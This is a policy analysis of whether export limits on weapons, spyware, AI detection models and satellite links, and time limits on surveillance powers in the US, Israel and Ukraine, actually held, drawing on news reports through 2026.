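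After delivery, an end-use promise is harder to check for an AI model than for a missile, because a model can be copied. Suppose that country X sells ministry Y 200 missiles and one model that finds soldiers in drone video. A year later, X's inspector counts 180 missiles and reads reports on the firing of the other 20, which accounts for all 200. The inspector also finds the model on Y's server, but Y could have given a perfect copy to the police and kept its own. If Y promises to delete the model after the war, the inspector can't check for copies elsewhere. The model also has to be on every drone that uses it, so the enemy may recover a copy from a wreck.

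Retraining makes the problem worse. If Y's engineers keep training the model on their own footage, its weights will no longer match the file that X licensed. They can also train a second model to imitate the first one's answers, and it need not contain any of the original weights. A rule on third-party transfer would have to specify whether either model is still X's product. X could hide a different mark in the weights it gives each customer, which might show who leaked a copy, but only if X found the copy and could examine it.

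Some exported software still depends on its seller. Pegasus stopped working properly in Saudi Arabia soon after NSO lost the right to maintain it, so Israel could restrict its use through the export licence. The CIA, by contrast, was still looking for its Stinger missiles seven years after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. A detection model on a drone runs without the seller's help, so revoking the licence after delivery wouldn't stop it working.

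## Do technical locks hold?

A seller that can't rely on licences or promises can build a technical lock into a product before shipping it. The lock is code or a hardware change that makes a forbidden use impossible, and it works without inspectors or the buyer's good faith. However, it can respond only to what a machine can measure, such as a telephone number, a speed or a position. Governments usually want to limit who uses a product and against whom, so the lock has to use such measurements as a stand-in.

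### Where the software runs

Suppose ministry Y, from the invented licence, rents a face-search service that the seller runs on its own servers, as Clearview does. Before returning any matches, the server can check the account, the date and the type of crime the clerk entered, and refuse the search if any falls outside the terms. The seller can change those checks overnight and close every account on the day of the ceasefire. Microsoft could suspend services to an Israeli intelligence unit because they ran in its data centres. But the seller can't see from its servers whether the clerk entered the true type of crime, or what Y does with the name afterwards.

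Y may insist on running the search itself so that a foreign company can't see whom it is looking for. The seller then hands over the software and a copy of the photographs. It can include the same checks and an expiry date, but they now run on Y's computers, and whoever controls a computer can eventually change what it does. The seller no longer sees the searches, so it wouldn't notice if Y removed the checks. They would stop a careless clerk, but would probably only delay a determined ministry with good engineers. The seller keeps some influence if Y needs updates or new photographs.

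A drone's guidance module has to work without a radio link, so it can't rely on a server to authorize its use. The maker could store a map in the module and program it not to steer outside territory T, but the module would then need its position, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation too. If the module stops working when it loses its position, it fails at the front, where Y needs it most, so few armies would buy it. If it keeps working, the limit has no effect there. The simplest modules also can't check whom they are chasing.

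Some products fall between the two. Ukraine's training platform keeps the battlefield footage on the ministry's computers, but the trained model may leave. NSO's customers run Pegasus but need the company to maintain it.

### Pegasus and the American number

NSO says Pegasus cannot work on phones whose numbers begin with +1, the US country code, according to The Algemeiner's *US State Department Phones Hacked With Israeli Company Spyware* (2021), which carries a Reuters report. Estrin (2022) reported for NPR that NSO also blocks its clients from targeting numbers in Israel, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The block uses the phone number as a stand-in for the person's country.

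Most people have a phone number from the country they live in. But the US State Department employees whose iPhones were infected with Pegasus in 2021, in a case centred on Uganda, had registered them with foreign numbers. Early reports counted nine employees, while the Council on Foreign Relations says there were a dozen. They were Americans working for the American government, the people NSO's block on US numbers was most obviously meant to protect, and it failed to protect them even if it worked exactly as NSO describes.

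The software can refuse a phone number without NSO learning whom a customer tried to hack. That suits intelligence agencies, but it meant nobody at NSO could notice that a permitted number belonged to an American diplomat. NSO said it had "no way to know who the targets of the customers are", according to TribLive. Its contracts did cover hacking that the lock missed. NSO said the allegations, if true, were "a blunt violation" of those terms, Fortune (2021) reported.

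### Estonia and the Russian numbers

Israel also limited Pegasus to protect its relations with Russia. Estonia began negotiating for the spyware in 2018. Israel at first approved, apparently unaware that Estonia wanted to use it on Russian phones, according to eesti.ca, an Estonian-Canadian news site. Estonia had made a large down payment on the $30 million price when a senior Russian defence official complained to Israel that Estonia had used the spyware on his phone. Israel then limited Estonia's use of it.

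Israel stopped Estonia from using Pegasus, according to eesti.ca, but The New Arab describes a narrower refusal, in August 2019, to let Estonia use it against Russian targets. Neither explains whether the software rejected Russian numbers or NSO only forbade Estonia to target them. A block on Russian numbers would have had the same flaw as the American block. It would have protected a Russian exile in Tallinn who had kept a Russian number, but not a Russian officer abroad with a local one.

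As far as anyone knows, this limit held from then on. Estonia wanted to target Russian phones and had paid for the means to do it, but there is no report that it did so afterwards. The evidence is thin because it comes largely from unnamed sources, and Estonia would have had good reason to keep a success secret.

### Rocket launchers that refused a missile

In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS, the truck-mounted rocket launchers it was giving Ukraine, so that they could not fire the ATACMS missile. According to DW, the rockets Ukraine received had a range of about 80 kilometres, while the missile could reach up to 300. The alteration would have kept Ukraine from firing ATACMS from these launchers even if it had bought the missiles from someone else. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* reported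 that the Pentagon had sent or promised 38 launchers by late November.

Officials feared that Ukraine would hit targets deep inside Russia and that Moscow would retaliate against the United States or NATO. Washington had made clear that its weapons were for targets in Ukraine, according to Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn’t fire long-range missiles*. The lock therefore used the type of missile, and so its range, as a proxy for which side of the border it would land on.

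Range is a rough guide to whether a weapon will land in Russia. Kharkiv is less than 50 kilometres from the Russian border, so a permitted rocket fired from there could land on Russian soil. A forbidden missile aimed at an ammunition depot in occupied Crimea would never have left Ukraine. The only safeguard against the first strike was Ukraine's promise not to hit Russia with the launchers. Ukraine had "honored that pledge", according to Newser's *US Tweaked the Weapons It Gave Ukraine*.

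The lock itself is untested. Ukraine wanted ATACMS badly, but Washington refused to supply them until 2023, and nobody has reported that Ukraine found any elsewhere and tried to load them. Until then, the limit that mattered was Washington's refusal. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, so by then it must have had launchers without the lock. From then on, only Ukraine's promise kept it from firing the missiles into Russia.

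### Starlink: place, registration and speed

A drone maker can hardly lock a guidance module, but many drones also depend on a satellite link, which the satellites' owner can lock. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Every connection passes through SpaceX's network, so the company can see each terminal's location, speed and account, and can cut it off at any moment.

SpaceX first limited Starlink by location. In February 2024 it said that Starlink was not active in Russia and that it did no business with the Russian government or army. But Russian troops were using terminals in occupied Ukraine, and Ukrainian military intelligence called the practice "systemic", according to Janes. Location could not stand in for the user at the front, because a Russian squad and a Ukrainian drone crew can be a few kilometres apart. The limit may well have held inside Russia, but it did not stop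 the Russian army from using Starlink.

By the end of 2025, Russia was putting Starlink antennas on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). Ukraine and SpaceX responded with two more limits in February 2026. SpaceX cut off terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with the Ukrainian authorities, and it made the rest stop working above a certain speed. The Record gives a preliminary limit of about 75 km/h and Kolomychenko gives 90 km/h, both below the usual speed of Russian strike drones.

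The limit uses speed as a sign that a terminal is on a drone. Under the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*, it also applies to authorised terminals, and Ukraine accepted the risk that an ambulance driving fast on a good road could lose its connection.

The registration lock worked quickly. After the cut-off on 5 February, Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days, which some sources thought limited their activity. OSW (2026) cites a Ukrainian defence adviser who reported that by 9 February Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. Kolomychenko expected the cut-off to inconvenience the Russian army but not to make its command collapse.

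Registration proves only that someone in Ukraine has vouched for a terminal, not that a Ukrainian is using it. The lock stopped Russian soldiers who simply had a terminal, but it failed against an organised effort to register terminals for Russia. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, exposed two people who had registered 76. In July it detained a man who had registered more than 1,000, according to 24 Канал's *СБУ разоблачила украинца, активировавшего 1000 терминалов Starlink для оккупантов* (2026). Officials had put the number of terminals working in Ukraine at more than 50,000, so these cases amount to about 2% of the total at most.

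Ukraine has been tightening its register of who owns each Starlink terminal, which it built to lock out the Russian army. Since June, owners who transfer a terminal have had to report it to the state within ten days (SUD.UA, *Starlink owners are required to report the transfer of the terminal*, 2026). The rules changed again in July (prm.ua, *Ukraine has changed the rules for registering Starlink terminals*, 2026). Civilians have to show a national identity document and a taxpayer number to register. The rules don't seem to set an end date for the register.

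### The cap on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's fast drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. In October 2026, a speed cap appeared on Starshield too. The dates come from RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026), ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026), Hourani's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (2026), and Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026).

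| Date (2026) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Starshield terminals lose their connection above about 160 km/h | RBC-Ukraine |
| 24 October | Ukraine's defence minister reports stable connections above 400 km/h | ABC News |
| About 9 November | The cap returns | Hourani |
| 15 November | Kyiv is still waiting for an explanation beyond "a technical issue" | RBC-Ukraine |
| 27 November | Military sources say the cap applies only over Russian-occupied territory | Myronyshena |

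If the cap was meant to stop attacks, speed was a poor way to identify them. Interceptor drones have to fly faster than the cap to catch a Shahed, and they usually meet Shaheds over occupied land. President Zelensky said the cap was weakening the defence of Ukraine's power plants before winter (Kullab, 2026, *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*). Myronyshena's military sources said the cap also led to heavy losses of medium-range strike drones and forced the army to cancel some missions.

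SpaceX denies imposing any restrictions in November, so the cap may be a fault rather than a deliberate limit. Ukraine tests the connection in different directions every day and gets the same result, and it would be strange for a fault to stop near the edge of occupied territory. But a mistaken setting could explain this, since SpaceX controls the service by area.

If the cap is deliberate, it is one of the clearest cases of a limit that held. Ukraine's army wants to exceed it during the war, and the country's president has publicly pleaded for its removal, but the drones still lose their connection. Ukraine can't get around SpaceX by controlling its own terminals, because they depend on SpaceX's satellites.

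An older limit bars Ukraine from using Starshield against targets inside Russia. Zelensky said Ukraine's defence ministry had asked for US approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink for defence over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. The limit still seems to be in place and has kept the link out of Russia, though Ukraine continues to strike Russia with long-range drones.

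### Who holds the key

The Israeli government controlled the block on American numbers in NSO's Pegasus spyware as much as NSO did. Israel first barred NSO from letting Pegasus target those numbers. It then approved a version called Phantom that could hack American phones, for use only by US law-enforcement agencies, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's summary of a New York Times investigation. The FBI paid for licences for two years and decided not to deploy it. The block therefore protected Americans from foreign governments only as long as Israel wished, and it would not have protected them from US agencies.

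It is harder to establish who controls the limits on Starshield. Musk says the US government owns and controls the system, so any limits come from the military and ultimately the president. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the October order came from inside the White House, but another senior official denied that the president had made such a request. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) reports these accounts, as well as Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that the government had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions. Vice President JD Vance hinted at coordination with Musk. Nine senators from both parties have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

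Musk accepted responsibility for restricting ordinary Starlink, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). He said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using a civilian product for offensive strikes, and that the service was for "civilian or defensive use". Under the published terms, Starlink is not intended for defensive weapons either. A supplier can reasonably object to its household internet service guiding bombs, but that objection doesn't cover Starshield, which is a military product.

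The confusion matters to the buyer because Ukraine didn't know whom to persuade, so it approached the State Department, Congress, the president and SpaceX at once. It thanked nearly all of them when the cap was lifted in October, but the cap was back two weeks later.

### The foreign off-switch

Musk himself has described the risk behind the buyer's objection. He wrote that if SpaceX turned Starlink off, "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately", adding that this was not a threat. The map used by the lock also raised a sovereignty issue for Ukraine, regardless of who drew it. Zelensky told reporters that by treating occupied land differently, "you are already partially recognizing the temporarily occupied territories as not ours".

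Buyers also suspect that a switch will be used for purposes other than preventing misuse. In the weeks around the October cap, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil facilities, because diesel was expensive in the United States before the midterm elections. The timing doesn't prove a connection. Most of those facilities are inside Russia, where Ukraine was already barred from using Starshield, so a cap over occupied Ukraine would have done little to protect them except by putting pressure on Ukraine.

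Ukraine has found no quick substitute for Starlink. NV's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions* (2026) reports that the defence ministry was checking and using backup channels on the day of the first cap, but the ministry still needed Washington to restore the service. A year earlier, according to DSCA, Ukraine had asked to buy a $150 million extension of its Starlink service through the US government, which gave it one more party to depend on. The EU signed a contract in December 2024 for its own satellite network, IRIS², but it will take years to build. Russia had its own satellite terminals to fall back on within days, though Russian satellite services are slower.

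Armies can also rely less on the satellite link. A satellite company has little control over a drone that can navigate and finish an attack without a pilot. Ukraine was already developing such drones because of Russian jamming, and the speed cap gives it another reason to do so. Suppliers that often restrict their service may therefore push buyers towards software that runs entirely on the drone, where no supplier can limit it.

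## Do time limits hold?

A legislature can limit a power without changing any software by adding a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless its supporters pass a renewal. Without a sunset clause, opponents have to pass a law to end the power.

In the United States, 41 senators can block the renewal of an expiring power, because ending a debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. If the power is permanent and the president vetoes its repeal, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers, which means 67 senators. An expiry clause helps opponents less where the government normally commands a majority in parliament, as in Israel. A limit tied to an event doesn't help them much either, because somebody has to declare that the event has happened. British ministers kept identity cards until 1952 by not declaring the wartime emergency over.

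### Two laws from the autumn of 2001

Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed one law with time limits and one without. The law without them, the authorisation of force of 18 September, lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who planned, carried out or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. It doesn't name any group or country.

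Presidents have used the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force much more widely than its wording suggests. Officials decided that it covered "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that isn't in the text, and relied on it for strikes in Yemen and Somalia. In 2014 the Obama administration used it against Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. The Bush administration also argued that it allowed the NSA to listen to some Americans' international calls without a warrant.

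Barbara Lee, the only member of Congress to vote against the 2001 authorisation, spent years trying to repeal it. In 2017 a House committee accepted her amendment to end it after 240 days, but the amendment was removed before the full House could vote. Congress repealed its separate 2002 authorisation for the war in Iraq in December 2025, 22 years after Saddam Hussein fell, but the 2001 authorisation is still in force.

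The Patriot Act of October 2001 contained the other kind of power. Before its Section 215, according to Liu (2021) in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, intelligence investigators could demand records only from carriers, hotels, storage companies and car-rental firms, and they needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power's agent. Section 215 let them ask for "any tangible thing" and required only that they wanted it for an authorised investigation.

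Congress set the power to expire on 31 December 2005. It then moved the date at least eight times, to February 2006, December 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011, June 2015, December 2019 and March 2020. Half of the extensions lasted about three months or less, and one was part of a defence spending act, which few members would vote down over a surveillance clause.

For much of this time the NSA was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only in the summer of 2013, so Congress extended the power in 2010 and 2011 without any public debate about its largest use. A deadline can force lawmakers to vote on a power, but it doesn't force an agency to tell the public how it uses that power.

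The next deadline had much more effect because the bulk collection was no longer secret. Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015 after senators failed to agree on a renewal. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the power until 2019 but placed new limits on surveillance, including an end to the bulk collection. Supporters needed a new law to get the power back, which gave critics leverage. The agencies reported no disruption from the gap, according to EFF.

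### How Section 215 ended

In March 2020 the House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms. Senate leaders knew it would fail there, so on 16 March the Senate instead approved a 77-day extension (Congressional Record, 2020). But the House had already left town, and the power had expired on 15 March. In May the Senate passed an amended long-term renewal. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his campaign, threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. Congress never revived the power.

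Section 215 did not disappear completely when it expired on 15 March 2020, because an earlier renewal contained a savings clause. Investigators can still use it in investigations that were open on that date, or in new ones about earlier events. Julian Sanchez, a surveillance specialist at the Cato Institute, told The New York Times at the time that a lapse of several weeks might therefore make little practical difference to the FBI.

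The exception could last a long time, since an inquiry opened in 2015 into a terrorist group may still be open in 2035 and could cover someone who joined the group in 2034. EFF warned that relying on the exception widely would defeat the purpose of the sunset, and asked the court that supervises intelligence surveillance to publicly restrict any such use. For new inquiries, however, investigators went back to the narrower rules of 2001. The limit held for those cases even though the government had wanted to keep the power.

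### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act dates from 2008, after the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping became public. It lets American agencies collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those foreigners. A special court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time. According to Michigan Public, the agencies use the power on hundreds of thousands of foreigners, and the government credits it with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

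Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal expired in April 2026, and Republican leaders could not get enough votes for another long one.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Votes on a five-year and an 18-month renewal fail; Congress extends the power to 30 April | New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) |
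| 30 April | The House votes 261–111 for an extension to 12 June | Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) |
| 5 June | A Senate vote to move ahead fails, with seven Republicans joining Democrats | CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) |
| 11 June | The House fails to pass a short extension and leaves for a recess | Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) |
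| 12 June | Section 702 expires | Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) |

Two disputes hindered an extension of Section 702. Members of both parties wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages, but the leadership kept offering bills that nobody could amend, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027 Even if the Statute Lapses* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that campaigns for the warrant rule. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats opposed any extension after that, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction in Congress* (2026), published on the day of the deadline.

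Surveillance under Section 702 has continued since the law expired. The special court approved the government's latest procedures on 17 March 2026, and under the law's transition rules an approval remains valid until its own end date. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until March 2027, nine months after the expiry. A government that gets its yearly approval shortly before a deadline can continue surveillance for most of another year, even if Congress does not renew the law.

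Companies can't refuse an order because the law it was issued under has expired. In 2008 Yahoo resisted an order issued under a temporary law that had since lapsed, and the court made it comply. Congress later strengthened the transition rules. According to the Brennan Center, companies now face fines of $250,000 a day or more if they refuse and are protected from lawsuits if they cooperate.

From March 2027 the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to fill the gap this would leave. If the president issued such an order, the limit would hold only if a court was willing to enforce it against him.

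Others want Congress to bring the power back before then. The Democrats won a majority in the November 2026 midterms, but the old Congress sits until January. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, are pressing for a renewal in those weeks. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), which expects that the new majority would reform the programme. Congress doesn't seem to have acted by 5 December. The time limit has already given critics a bargaining position, but it won't be clear until March whether it ends any surveillance.

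### Tracing Covid patients with a counter-terrorism tool

Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, has for years collected phone company data showing where phones were and when. It built the system to find terrorists, but in March 2020 the government ordered it to trace people infected with Covid-19. The health ministry sent the Shin Bet a patient's details, the Shin Bet identified phones that had been near the patient's long enough to risk infection, and the ministry texted their owners to go into quarantine. The system's use had spread from finding terrorists to tracking people who had done nothing wrong. The system also found contacts quickly when the country had few human tracers.

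Israel's government first authorized the Shin Bet's tracking through emergency regulations, without a law from the Knesset, its parliament. On 26 April 2020 the High Court ruled that continuing it beyond the first weeks required legislation. Ministers prepared a bill but shelved it in June, when cases were low and the Shin Bet's chief was reluctant to continue, and the tracking stopped. Cases rose again within weeks, and in July the Knesset passed a temporary law that restarted it.

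On 1 March 2021 the court went further, ruling that from mid-March the Shin Bet could trace the contacts only of patients who did not cooperate with human tracers or reported no contacts. This limit held even though the government had wanted to keep the wider programme, but it was imposed by the court before the law was due to expire.

The programme had ended by that summer, but when the Omicron variant appeared in late November 2021, the government brought the tracking back overnight, again by emergency regulation. The High Court declined to stop it. This time ministers let the regulations expire after less than a week, on 2 December. It is reassuring that the regulations expired on time, but worrying that a power courts and lawmakers had spent a year narrowing could return without a vote in the Knesset.

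Meanwhile, the Shin Bet kept the underlying phone data, which it had before the pandemic. The government also wants to add to the agency's standing powers. *Future Proofing Surveillance Law in Israel* (Cahane, 2026) describes a proposal published in December 2023 to let the agency search devices remotely with spyware and carry out offensive cyber operations.

### Other people's security cameras

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army worried that its enemies could watch Israeli troops through badly protected security cameras. On 14 October the government issued emergency regulations that let soldiers break into the computers running fixed cameras without telling the owners. It issued regulations for the Shin Bet on 17 October. The danger was real, and Ukraine faces the same one from Russia.

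The defence ministry wanted at least six more months by November, according to CTech's *Amid security concerns, IDF wants access to stationary cameras*. The Knesset has since passed a law and extended it four times:

| Step | Power lasts until | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 7 December 2023, replacing the regulations | 5 June 2024 | – |
| First extension, 2024 | 31 December 2024 | – |
| Second extension, around the end of 2024 | 30 June 2025 | – |
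| Third extension, 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 13–4 |
| Fourth extension, 24 December 2025 | One more year | 10–0 |

The dates up to 2024 come from the government's bill of May 2024, the date of the second extension comes from a defence ministry memorandum, and the date of the third comes from Sokol's *MKs pass bill extending IDF, Shin Bet’s authority to hack into civilian security cameras*. At most 17 of the Knesset's 120 members voted on either of the last two extensions.

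The Knesset's minutes of a committee meeting, *פרוטוקול מס' 315 מישיבת ועדת החוץ והביטחון* (2024), give some idea of the scrutiny before the second extension. The public part lasted 22 minutes, and relatives of hostages in Gaza spoke for much of it. Ram Ben Barak, an opposition member, asked why the power covered the whole country, including a farmer's camera in his cowshed. The defence ministry's lawyer replied that it would be better to answer in the closed session. Eldad Ben Giora, of an Israeli digital-rights group, suggested limiting the power to about 30 kilometres from Gaza and requiring a court order. He also asked how often the army had used it, and whether anyone had first asked the owners to change their passwords. The committee gets monthly reports on such questions, but the public doesn't see them.

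The power had another limit besides its dates. Until the end of 2025, soldiers and agents could use it only for purposes connected with the war's "significant military operations". In its notes to the May 2024 bill, the government stressed that if those operations ended early, nobody could use the power even though the law was still in force.

After a ceasefire began in Gaza, the Knesset voted on 1 December 2025 to end the wartime state of emergency. But when it extended the camera-hacking law later that month, it removed the law's link to military operations, as The Times of Israel's *Knesset passes law allowing IDF, Shin Bet to hack into civilian security cameras* (2025) reports. Ynet's *Approved in first reading* describes the replacement wording, which lets the army act to keep its operations running and the Shin Bet act to stop others from seeing footage, on a specific factual basis.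 The Knesset had also limited a law that lets the government restrict foreign broadcasters to the state of emergency, but it extended that law to the end of 2027 whether or not there is one, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities’ power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security* (2025).

The government argued that the threat came from hackers and would continue after the fighting ended. Iranian hackers had recently broken into former prime minister Naftali Bennett's Telegram account. Events partly supported the argument, since Israel was at war with Iran two months later. But the government had issued the first regulations within a week in 2023, so a lapse would have left the army without the power for days rather than months. By the strict test, the war condition is a limit that its author removed when it was about to apply. The current extension should expire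 at the end of December 2026, and nobody seems to have reported another one yet.

### Martial law in Ukraine

Ukraine's martial law ends automatically unless the president issues a new decree and parliament approves it. It has been extended 21 times, the first two times for 30 days and since then for 90 days at a time. The limit is still untested because Russia is still attacking, so these extensions aren't evidence that it is weak. However, Ukraine cannot legally hold national elections under martial law, so members of parliament elected in 2019 for five years keep their seats each time they vote to extend it.

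Ukraine also relies on martial law to suspend some of its human-rights duties. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state at war depart from certain rights, as far as the situation strictly requires, if it notifies the Council of Europe. Ukraine gave this notice in 2022 and sent a similar one to the United Nations. These notices have no expiry date of their own. Ukraine reports each extension of martial law, and the suspension continues with it.

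In April 2024, while still at war, Ukraine narrowed its own exemption without a deadline forcing it to. It withdrew parts of the European notice, including those on religious freedom, discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, but kept the suspension of the right to private life, the main protection against surveillance.

Some new laws, by contrast, start only after martial law ends. A 2024 law requiring officials to consult the public on their plans takes effect a year after martial law ends, so each time parliament extends martial law, it also delays this check on the government. If the war ends in a partial ceasefire and martial law continues, the wait could be long.

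### Renewals and lapses

| Power | Renewals | Lapses | Did the time limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 authorisation of force | None needed | None possible | There is none |
| Section 215 | At least 8 | 2 | Yes, for new cases since March 2020 |
| Section 702 | At least 5 | 1 | Too early to tell; collection can continue to March 2027 |
| Israeli phone tracking | Several | At least 2 | The last one did; courts set the main limits |
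| Israeli camera power | 4 | 0 | No; the Knesset moved the dates and dropped the link to the war |
| Ukraine's martial law | 21 | 0 | Untested |

Excluding the phone tracking, which is hard to count precisely, there were at least 38 renewals and three lapses. More than half of the renewals were Ukraine's, and without them there were 17 renewals and three lapses. Even that comparison overstates how well the time limits work, because the 2015 lapse lasted a day and the 2026 lapse has not yet stopped any collection.

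Before each of the three American lapses, critics in both parties had objected for years, but they won only when some other dispute deprived the supporters of the few votes they needed. No majority ever decided that the danger had passed. Congress let Section 215 expire in 2015 because a leak had shown what the NSA was doing with it, and in 2020 because the two chambers passed different bills and the president turned against the FBI. Section 702 expired after quarrels over a nominee and warrants. In each case a sunset clause gave the critics their opportunity. Opponents of the 2001 authorisation of force have also had allies in both parties, but no such deadline.

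Israeli ministers stopped the phone tracking in June 2020 and December 2021, when they thought they could manage without it. They had human tracers to use instead, and in 2020 the agency running the system did not want the job. The army, by contrast, asked to keep its access to the cameras each time that access was due to expire.
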